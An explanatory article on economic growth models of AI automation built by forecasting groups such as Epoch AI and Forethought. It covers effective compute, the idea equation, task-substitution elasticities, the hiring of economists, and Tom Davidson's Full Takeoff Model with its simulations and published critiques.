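# Economic models of AI automation built by AI forecasting groups since 2023

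## What are these models, and what does a reader need to know first?

Economic models of AI automation are sets of equations that link the computing power going into AI, the share of human work that AI can do, and the output of the economy. Researchers use them to estimate how fast AI, investment and output would grow if machines could do more and more work. Economists have modelled automation for decades. Since 2023, AI forecasting groups (organisations whose main work includes predicting the pace and effects of AI) have been building their own models.

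A country can turn part of this year's output into more machines next year, but it can't do the same with workers, whose numbers grow only as fast as the population. If AI can do what workers do, that limit goes away, because money spent on chips buys more labour. The extra output then pays for more chips and research, which let AI take on more tasks and raise output again. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that standard growth theory predicts explosive growth by default once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They put the odds of explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

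People in this field use "explosive growth" loosely. Erdil and Besiroglu mean a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%, about ten times the usual growth rate. Other writers mean growth whose rate keeps rising, and a few mean a quantity that goes to infinity in finite time.

### The groups and their models

The main works, in rough order of date:

- The Full Takeoff Model (2023), by Tom Davidson, simulates the path from partial to total automation; Davidson's equations are in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.
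- Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to measure how much progress a given amount of research buys. All three worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.
- Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an integrated assessment model: it joins a technical account of AI development to a model of the whole economy, so that each affects the other.
- Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, asks whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.
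- Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), put numbers on the same scenario.
- Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how far AI laboratories can replace computing power with researchers, or the reverse.
- Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) is a critique of the data behind such estimates.
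- Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add feedback from the wider economy.
- Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI research is already speeding itself up. The lead author works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

Davidson contributed to four of these works and Whitfill to three. The two Forethought papers also draw heavily on one set of 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges. Agreement among several of the models is therefore weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

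Three tools appear in nearly all of them.

### Effective compute

AI developers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The raw count is a poor measure of progress because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the amount of computation by the efficiency of the algorithms in use at the time.

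Suppose a laboratory owns 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By the figures in *GATE*, each costs about $30,000 and can perform roughly 3 × 10^22 operations a year, so together they can perform 3 × 10^25. Over the next year, the laboratory's researchers find algorithms that need a third as many operations for the same result. The same chips can now do work that would have taken 9 × 10^25 operations a year with the old algorithms, and this figure is the laboratory's effective compute. If the laboratory also buys another 1,000 chips, its effective compute reaches 18 × 10^25, six times the starting figure with twice the hardware.

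In this example, a software improvement raises the value of every chip already in the building, while a better chip design helps only those who buy the new chips.

The older studies that Epoch AI used for *GATE* found that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a fixed result every 9 to 16 months, a gain of 1.7 to 2.5 times a year. The newer estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect are higher, at 3 times a year for pretraining (the first, largest stage of training a model) and either 3.5 or 10 times a year for the whole training process. If a laboratory's hardware grew 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the total stock of AI chips is growing, its effective compute would rise roughly 1,000-fold in three years on the lowest of these newer estimates and 36,000-fold on the highest.

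A deeper problem is that an algorithm's efficiency may depend on the size of the model, in which case no single multiplier is right for all sizes. One estimate in the same collection puts pretraining progress at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Epoch AI lists this problem among GATE's limitations. The forecasting groups use the measure anyway because they need one quantity that money can buy and that predicts what AI can do, and they have found nothing better.

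### The idea equation

Something has to produce those better algorithms, and the models nearly all use the same equation for it:

rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, which could be the efficiency of AI software, the computing power a dollar buys, or the total factor productivity of a whole economy (output per unit of combined labour and capital). R is the research input, which could be people, money, or AI systems doing the work of people. δ is a constant that sets the scale. Most of the arguments are about the other two symbols.

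λ (lambda) measures the loss from duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 it takes four times as many, because people chase the same ideas and get in each other's way.

β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate and the last term on the right into A^(−β). If β is 1, then each time the technology doubles, the same research team achieves half the percentage growth it did before. If β is zero, past success makes no difference. (Notation varies. Erdil and colleagues write the equation in its growth-rate form, and GATE's equations have φ where this one has β.)

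The case β = 0 and λ = 1 is the growth model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990. It implies that doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Another economist, Charles Jones, argued in 1995 that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this. He proposed a version, called semi-endogenous growth, in which steady progress needs ever more research. Later evidence mostly favours Jones. A 2020 paper by Nick Bloom, Jones and two colleagues (abstract on the page *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*) reports that doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

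Research can still have high returns even as ideas get harder to find. For steady growth, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which happens when the technology grows λ/β times as fast as the research input. This ratio, r, is called the returns to research, and it is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the chip example, density doubled about 22 times over some 45 years while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so r is around 5. For the productivity of the whole economy, the estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use imply an r of only about 0.3.

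The forecasting groups care so much about r because it determines whether growth speeds up or slows down when AI does the research. With a fixed team of humans and a positive β, percentage growth dwindles. But suppose the technology is AI software, and research input R rises in proportion to the software's quality A. The percentage growth rate then varies with A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner. If r is below 1, percentage growth still dwindles. This result rests on the big assumption that research needs no inputs besides the AI software.

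Much depends on measuring r, but Erdil and colleagues are pessimistic about how well anyone can do it. One difficulty is deciding whose research to count. For chess engine software, R could include only the few people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one, which gives a much lower r for the same progress. Another difficulty is that the data are often too weak to show that research matters at all. In many practical cases, no measure of research input fits significantly better than assuming that research has no effect (λ = 0). Nobody believes that assumption, so the data must be inadequate, which is a reason to distrust any estimate of r given without a wide range.

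### Output from many tasks

The third tool turns automation into economic output. It treats the economy as a long list of tasks and asks how well plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Above one, the economy can largely work around a scarce task. Below one the scarce task holds everything back, and Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, accordingly describe this as a "weak link" production function. Most of the models keep σ fixed, hence the name constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With equally weighted tasks the formula is

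output = (average of X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and X is the amount of each task that gets done. At σ = 0.5, ρ equals −1, and output becomes one divided by the average of 1/X. This is the arithmetic of a job with stages that follow one another, where the time for the whole job is the sum of the times for its stages.

Output is 1 when one unit of labour works on every task. If machines then do half the tasks in unlimited amounts, those tasks take no time, the job takes half as long, and output doubles. Output can't more than double, however many machines anyone adds, because the other half of the job still takes as long as before.

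That is the ceiling if the displaced workers stop working. If they move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those tasks has twice as many people and takes half as long, so output quadruples. With 95% of tasks automated, the remaining tasks take a twentieth of the original time, so the ceiling is 20 times the starting output if displaced workers stop working, and 400 times (20 × 20) if they all move to the remaining tasks.

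These ceilings are very sensitive to the elasticity, as the same calculation at two other values shows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Half automated, workers leave | Half automated, workers move | 95% automated, workers leave | 95% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 2.1 times | 42 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 32 times | 160,000 times | 3.2 million times |

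At an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, the ceiling is so high that it barely limits output. Two economists who agree completely about AI's abilities could still differ by a factor of thousands in their output estimates, only because one thinks tasks are somewhat easier to substitute for one another.

Workers who stay on the unautomated tasks also end up with most of the income in this set-up, because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their money on them. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Sectors where productivity rises quickly, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, and sectors where it rises slowly come to dominate. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. In their model, automating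 more tasks raises the share of income going to machines, while adding more machines to tasks already automated lowers it, so the share depends on which effect is stronger.

However, a ceiling on output can still allow fast growth, because the ceiling rises as more tasks are automated. If σ = 0.5 and workers can move freely between tasks, going from 50% to 95% automation raises the ceiling a hundredfold. Spread over a century, that allows growth of nearly 5% a year. Spread over ten years, it allows 58% a year, well above Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, even though people still do 5% of tasks. Such growth would also require an enormous number of machines, which the example assumes are available at no cost. At 100% automation, the ceiling disappears. Growth in these models therefore depends heavily on how quickly tasks are automated and whether the last few ever are.

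The same formula works for research, which is also made up of tasks. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses separate CES functions for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research.

### Where the tools came from

Jones (1995) supplied the idea equation, and Aghion and colleagues supplied the many-task economy, which they applied to both research and ordinary production. The link from computing power to AI ability came from outside economics. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. In a 2021 report, also for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked whether the world economy could grow ten times as fast if AI could replace human labour. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*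 lists Cotra's framework and the model of Aghion and colleagues as its sources, and Epoch AI built *GATE* on the work of Jones, Cotra and Davidson. Academic economists had meanwhile reached the same extreme case separately. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023) review what growth theory implies if AI can do essentially all work. By 2026 Trammell had co-written the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and Korinek had written one with Davidson.

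## Why did AI forecasting groups hire economists?

The forecasting groups had taken their equations from academic economics, and in 2024 one of them, Epoch AI, sought an economist to work on such models full time. It advertised for a Researcher on the Economics of AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk post. The advertisement appeared in about April or May, judging by the forum's *Economics* listing. The main task was to develop and analyse an integrated assessment model of AI automation, the project that became GATE. Epoch also wanted research on how chip makers divide their output among competing laboratories, how laboratories split their chips between training new models and running existing ones, and how rapid automation would affect jobs and wages.

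Epoch offered $110,000 to $150,000 a year for full-time remote work and expected two to four major reports a year. Applicants needed extensive experience of economic theory and research, and a deep interest in machine learning. Papers in economics journals were only "nice to have", whereas university economics departments generally treat them as essential when hiring.

Epoch already tracked how much computation went into AI models and how fast the total was growing. A model of the whole economy also needs other assumptions, such as how much of each year's output people will invest in chips instead of consuming, and how wages will respond as machines take over tasks. Economists have argued over these questions for decades, and a newcomer can easily assume an answer without realizing it, for instance by picking a convenient elasticity of substitution.

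Most economists knew little about training compute or algorithmic efficiency, and many people in AI knew little about economics. *GATE* has the stated aim of explaining each field to the other. On its page *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI justifies the work by saying that there are strong arguments for expecting transformative effects, but that their nature and timing are still uncertain. That is a reason to hire people who can build formal models. A job justified this way was also likely to attract economists who already took transformative AI seriously.

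### Epoch AI loses its modellers and finds new ones

Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, co-wrote GATE and has stayed involved with Epoch AI. In December 2025, Potlogea co-hosted an episode of its podcast on explosive growth, the decline of junior jobs and AI's effect on interest rates, with the economist Luis Garicano as guest.

Two of the other authors, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left Epoch in April 2025, a month after GATE came out. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. The advertised post had reported to Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director. Erdil was a senior researcher who led and mostly wrote Epoch's weekly newsletter, which launched in December 2024 with Erdil's *Announcing Gradient Updates* (2024). The two had also worked on *Explosive growth from AI automation* and *Estimating Idea Production*, so after they left,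 most of Epoch's published work on growth had come from people who no longer worked there.

Epoch's most senior economist is now Phil Trammell, Korinek's co-author on the review of growth theory. Trammell probably joined in the spring or early summer of 2026. Trammell appeared on Epoch's podcast as a Stanford economist in October 2025, and still listed only Stanford as an affiliation in March 2026, in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Trammell's first written piece for Epoch followed on 9 June, and by 31 July Epoch was using the title "head of economics" in its newsletter, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch's staff page, Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell*, still gives the title as senior researcher. Trammell also has a post at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, working with Erik Brynjolfsson and Charles Jones.

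Trammell's first big report for Epoch, in July 2026, is a fair example of what a growth economist can add. In standard models, doubling the number of automated researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell argues that this is implausible, because somebody has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results, and that the models have no parameter for how well this can be done.

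Isabel Juniewicz, a senior researcher with a master's degree in economics from the University of California, Los Angeles, has published at Epoch since February 2026. According to Epoch AI's staff page *Isabel Juniewicz*, Juniewicz had worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Forethought, and so was already part of the same small community. Juniewicz's work is mostly measurement. Juniewicz found that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had been growing by an average of 72% a year and had reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Another piece put spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

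Modellers need these numbers because every model of this kind requires an estimate of how much money is going into chips. They also need data to check the models against, and official GDP, the obvious choice, may understate US growth. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and pays other companies to make them. In August 2026, Juniewicz, Trammell and two colleagues estimated that US statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the country, and that US growth has been about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported as a result. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. If they are right, someone who compared a model's predicted growth with the official figures might reject the model because of an accounting convention.

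David Roodman, who modelled the long-run growth of the world economy for Open Philanthropy in 2020, has also written for Epoch AI, though that doesn't mean he is on its staff. Roodman and Lynette Bye reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, faster than the price of any other transformative technology.

Epoch was still expanding in July 2026, when it planned to grow from roughly 30 people to 70. Its job advertisement from that year, *(Senior) Researcher*, offers $100,000 to $160,000 for researchers and $150,000 to $250,000 for senior researchers. The bottom of the range has hardly changed since 2024, but an experienced economist can now earn considerably more than the 2024 post would have paid.

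### METR and the Elasticity Institute

METR is best known for measuring the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. These measurements don't show whether better AI systems will speed up the research that produces their successors. To study that, METR needed to model AI research as a production process with inputs, outputs and diminishing returns, which is a standard kind of model in economics.

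Tom Cunningham works on both the time measurements and models of recursive self-improvement at METR. According to METR's staff page, Cunningham has a doctorate from the London School of Economics and was an assistant professor in Stockholm before working as an economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter. Cunningham's last job before METR was on OpenAI's economic research team, where Cunningham co-wrote a study of how people use ChatGPT before leaving in September 2025.

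Parker Whitfill, whose estimates with Cheryl Wu of how far researchers can replace computing power appeared the same year, had joined METR by September 2026. Both economists and non-economists have criticized METR's economists. The newsletter Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has objected to their assumptions about utility (economists' measure of how well off people are). Hiring economists may make such assumptions easier to find and dispute, even if the assumptions remain controversial.

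In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* listed a new affiliation, the Elasticity Institute, for all nine of its authors, in addition to their usual employers. Cunningham and Whitfill are at METR, and Trammell is at Stanford and Epoch. The other six are at Stanford, Virginia, Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, MIT and Yale. The paper is about elasticities, since its test for whether AI progress will keep accelerating depends on multiplying them together around each feedback loop.

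Cunningham and colleagues thank METR for administrative and financial support and Constellation, a centre in Berkeley that provides space for AI safety researchers, for hosting them. They don't name the institute's founders, and METR's support for one paper doesn't show that it funds the institute. Still, METR employs the lead author and helped pay for the work, so the institute has some connection to the forecasting groups. It seems to let economists at several universities work with METR and Epoch while keeping their posts.

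Forethought and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies forecasts, have relied more on co-authors than on prominent hires. Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* with academic economists, including Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. The Forecasting Research Institute's March 2026 survey, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, compared the forecasts of academic economists with those of AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. Seven of its 15 authors list the institute as their affiliation, Karger is at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and the other seven are at universities.

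Halperin is an author of that survey, Davidson's paper and the Elasticity Institute's paper, and Trammell is an author of two of the three. Epoch, METR, Forethought and the Forecasting Research Institute all publish with university economists, but many of the names are the same, so these collaborations could easily look like a broader movement in the profession than they are.

### The AI companies are hiring too

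AI companies have been recruiting economists at the same time, and they have much more to offer than forecasting groups. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, a Washington Post article, that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading professors since May. Alexander Imas went from the University of Chicago to Google. Jones, the economist behind the idea equation, went from Stanford to Anthropic, and Korinek, one of Davidson's recent co-authors, went there from Virginia.

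According to Tiku, professors have prestige but earn moderate salaries compared with other elites, and an AI company can offer them better pay and perhaps stock options. It can also offer data that nobody outside can see, huge computing resources and a chance to work on what it presents as the most urgent problem in the world. The three professors are on leave from their universities, so none of them had to resign.

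Some of these economists took up AI out of interest in the subject, long before the money arrived. Korinek switched from studying financial crises to studying AI in 2015, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole 2026, University of Virginia). Trammell had worked on AI and economic theory for years before Epoch appointed him.

A non-profit group can't match an AI company's stock options or data, but it can let people publish and keep their university jobs. Epoch's 2024 advertisement was open to part-time applicants. Such a group also offers quick publication and readers in government and at the AI laboratories. For Cunningham, freedom to publish seems to have mattered a lot. In a farewell message to OpenAI colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to WIRED's sources, as reported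 in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

Economists at the two kinds of employer do fairly similar research with similar methods, and a few work with both. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues. The paper models an economy in which AI automates a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030 and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. At Google DeepMind, Imas is leading a research programme on the economics of artificial general intelligence. Andrew Koh, who is also affiliated with the Elasticity Institute, is a co-author of the programme's first project.

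The bigger difference is access to data. An economist at Anthropic may be able to look up figures that METR has to guess. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like AI companies to disclose, including how quickly algorithms are improving inside the laboratories and how research spending divides between people, data and computing power. But Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that a company's records of how people use its chatbot can't show whether a worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent. Watching a company reorganise its work would be more informative.

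### How independent are they?

Economists' independence is a concern at the companies. WIRED, citing four anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Brad Carson told Tiku of receiving policy papers from former academics whose new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. Carson didn't name the firms, so the claim can't be checked. Hostility towards AI companies seems an unlikely motive, though, because Carson chairs a political fund that Anthropic backs.

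Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation focused on AI's effects on workers, expects the new hires to push for the release of more data, and notes that Anthropic already shares information on how people use its models. But she worries that few experts both understand the subject and have the public's trust, and that the public loses out if those few can no longer speak freely. Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks the effect extends well beyond the people hired, because researchers who hope to work at Anthropic may already be adjusting what they study and recommend.

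The forecasting groups have a less direct financial interest in AI, but they still have conflicts of interest. OpenAI paid for the original version of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024. Besiroglu and Erdil later founded a company that stands to profit from the automation they had forecast, although their main papers on growth came first. Recruitment is a less obvious source of bias. An economist who thinks AI will be a minor technology has little reason to apply to an organisation devoted to predicting its effects, and the organisation has little reason to hire them.

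So far the new economists have often argued against faster and more dramatic change, which would be surprising if this bias were severe. Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up research could delay or prevent a runaway acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI's feedback on its own development is not yet strong enough to sustain one, though it seems to be getting stronger. Outsiders can also test some of the results themselves. Epoch put GATE online as an interactive model, so anyone who thinks its parameters were chosen to produce a convenient result can enter different ones and see how growth changes.

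## How did the 2023 Full Takeoff Model simulate the path to full automation?

Tom Davidson released the Full Takeoff Model in January 2023 while working at Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and built a website where anyone can change the assumptions, according to its paper *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy estimates how long AI will take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to readily automating all of them, a period Davidson calls takeoff. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could do remotely, such as a plumber working out why a boiler has failed. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can readily automate a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their work and could make them within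 a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough chips to replace everyone who does the task.

Davidson roughly estimates that AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. World output was about $100 trillion, half of it went to workers, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion. Davidson says the 20% figure is arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. The starting point is also defined by what AI could do, so regulation or caution could delay the actual effects for years.

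### The effective compute gap

The model ties AI's abilities to the effective compute in the largest training run. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would require a training run of 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. He multiplied Ajeya Cotra's median estimate for AI that could transform the economy, 10^35 FLOP, by ten because doing every cognitive task is harder. The largest training run up to July 2022 had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the requirement was about 300 billion times larger.

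The effective compute gap is the ratio between the requirement for all cognitive tasks and the requirement for 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% threshold at 10^32, but anything from one to eight seemed plausible. Takeoff time is then a distance divided by a speed:

takeoff time = effective compute gap ÷ growth of effective compute

with the gap in orders of magnitude and the growth in orders of magnitude per year. Ignoring any help from AI, Davidson expected growth of about 0.7 a year at first, while laboratories put a rising share of the world's AI chips into a single training run. Once that share hit a limit, growth would drop to about 0.4. The average over four orders of magnitude is roughly 0.5, so takeoff lasts eight years. With a gap of two, it lasts only two or three years, because the rising share of chips covers half the distance.

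Davidson had only weak evidence for the size of the gap. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gave a lower figure. A brain 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would gain 120, though this is a very speculative extrapolation. Training an AI model ten times larger might take 100 times the computation, which suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude. There was also reason to expect a small gap whatever the abilities involved, because if automating part of a job means reorganising all of it, firms may wait until AI can do nearly the whole job.

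One reviewer, David Schneider-Joseph, thought Davidson had combined this evidence wrongly. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, Schneider-Joseph points out that AI had already passed the whole human range in some fields, such as Go, before it had entered the range in others. The relevant distance is between the easiest valuable task and the hardest, and the human range within a single field is poor evidence for it because that range can be far wider or far narrower. Comparisons between fields and comparisons of brain size are more relevant, but they only give lower bounds on the distance. If one implies at least two orders of magnitude and another at least five, the answer is at least five, and averaging them makes takeoff look too fast. The full-length *Takeoff speeds report* credits Schneider-Joseph with a helpful picture of the problem, a tide rising over a landscape of tasks,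 but Davidson's best guess stayed at four orders of magnitude. This estimate is mostly judgement, and it is the most disputed number in the model after the requirement for full automation.

### One step of the simulation

The eight-year estimate leaves out the feedback that the model was built to study. The full simulation moves forward in short time steps, and each one goes like this:

1. **Investment buys chips and research.** Spending follows fixed growth rates that jump when the world "wakes up" to AI, which happens once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. After that, worldwide spending on AI chips doubles every three years or so, and the share of chips in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches its limit. Human and other non-AI inputs to hardware research grow 17% a year instead of 4%, and the number of people in software research grows 25% instead of 20%.
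2. **Research improves hardware and software.** Both follow the idea equation. Each doubling of cumulative research gives about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys, but only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. These are the model's values of r.
3. **Effective compute rises.** The model multiplies the money spent on the largest training run by the computing power per dollar and by software efficiency.
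4. **The larger training run automates more tasks.** A curve running from 20% of tasks at 10^32 to 100% at 10^36 gives the new share. Research tasks have slightly lower thresholds, so AI automates research ahead of the rest of the economy.
5. **The automated tasks raise output and research.** People move immediately to the tasks that remain. Higher output pays for more chips, and the extra research improves hardware and software in the next step.

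Davidson's best guess for the elasticity of substitution in step 5 is about two-thirds. At that value, automating half of all tasks at least doubles output, and could raise it eightfold if AI were unlimited. The same formula applies to research, where the gains from investment and automation multiply. If each doubles the research input, the total is four times as large. The model then raises this total to the power 0.7 (the λ of the idea equation) to allow for duplicated effort, so research advances about 2.6 times as fast.

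AI speeds up some kinds of work more than others, because some tasks need buildings and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI with no extra capital would raise output about sixfold and hardware research a hundredfold. The supply of chips for running experiments limits software research in the same way.

Step 3 also assumes, less obviously, that better algorithms bring the same proportional gain at every scale. As a counterexample, Schneider-Joseph cites transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, whose advantage over an older type, the LSTM, grew with the size of the training run. Going from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP would make that advantage about 150 times larger, and three such breakthroughs would multiply to a factor of several million. Davidson's method would then badly underestimate how much software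 progress helps at the scale where full automation happens.

### What the simulations predicted

Davidson built up to the final estimate in stages, and the changes along the way are as informative as the result:

| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Fuller simulation, no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model with best-guess settings | 5 years |
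| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 years |

AI's help therefore shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The last row comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with settings drawn at random between cautious and aggressive values. If the settings imply that AI could already automate over 1% of the economy or over 5% of research, the analysis keeps the requirement for full automation and redraws all the other settings until they no longer imply this. Redrawing lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. In many runs, research is also much easier to automate than other work.

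The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and in 80% of the simulations it took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for full automation was 2043, with a 10% chance that it would happen before 2030 and at least a 10% chance that it wouldn't happen before 2100. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and full automation in 2045, so results varied between runs of the model.

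Davidson's own median was also three years, but he gave a wider range, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. The model assumes that firms use AI as soon as it works, which makes takeoff too fast. It also assumes smooth progress, but a sudden jump in ability could cross even a wide gap very quickly.

Schneider-Joseph worried about both assumptions. Growth can run away only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. On the other hand, Schneider-Joseph wouldn't have been shocked if a new trick like chain-of-thought prompting (getting a language model to write out its reasoning) had led to full automation within a few years. The Full Takeoff Model can represent such a trick only as a year of unusually fast software progress.

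### Which assumptions matter most

Davidson and Epoch moved each setting from its cautious to its aggressive value while leaving the others alone. Davidson ranked the most important for the length of takeoff as follows:

1. the effective compute needed for full automation
2. the effective compute gap
3. the penalty for doing research in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier research is to automate than other work
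6. how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back research
7. how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer

The requirement for full automation comes first because it affects both the size of the gap AI must cross and the speed of crossing it. If AI needs only a little more effective compute than the largest training run so far, the gap can't be large, and laboratories can still put many more of the world's chips into one run. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034.

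The last item on the list has a larger effect on the date of full automation. Under the best-guess settings, by the time anyone could train an AI for every cognitive task, there would be enough chips to run about 10 trillion copies of it. A slightly weaker AI could use some of that spare computing power to think for longer. Allowing for this brings full automation forward by about five years.

Changing one setting at a time can mislead, though, because, as Schneider-Joseph points out, a setting may matter a great deal when the others are at their best-guess values and much less when they are at other values. For example, the same change to the parallel research penalty delays full automation by five years on the best-guess settings but by only about two on the aggressive ones. Schneider-Joseph asked for the average effect of each setting across all values of the others, and for the effects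 of changing settings in pairs.

### A strange result in the code

Davidson concluded from the model that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives sooner. This is because a wider gap in difficulty between 20% automation and full automation means that AI reaches 20% earlier and has longer to help with research.

A critic who examined the code found a related result that is harder to defend. Suppose someone learns that the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, but learns nothing new about the tasks AI will automate first. The 20% threshold stays at 10^32, so the gap grows from four orders of magnitude to seven. There seems to be no reason for the 6% wake-up point to move, but in the model it comes about two and a half years earlier.

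This happens because of how the code spaces its thresholds. It divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and puts 50% automation four steps below the top, 20% seven steps below, 10% eight and a half, and 5% nine and a half. Widening the gap to make the hardest tasks harder also widens the steps below 20%, which makes the easiest tasks easier. The 5% threshold is about 4 × 10^30 with a gap of four orders of magnitude, but about 3 × 10^29, less than a tenth of that, with a gap of seven.

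Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too. That is a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing about the individual tasks, but the code also applies it when a user's new evidence concerns only the hardest tasks, where it is a bad rule. When the critic held the lower thresholds constant, the same change did not affect the wake-up date and gave a takeoff of 11 years instead of 8.6.

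The critic also disputed the general lesson, which holds only if whatever widens the gap leaves everything else unchanged. Practical obstacles to using AI might widen the gap and also make it harder for AI to substitute for human researchers. With settings chosen to represent that case, the model gives a slower takeoff and later full automation.

### How much does parallel research help?

Trent Kannegieter wrote a second critique and published it with Davidson's encouragement. It gives five arguments for later dates, concerning training data, abstract reasoning, GDP growth, a possible war over Taiwan, and the parallel research penalty, which is the third most important setting in the model.

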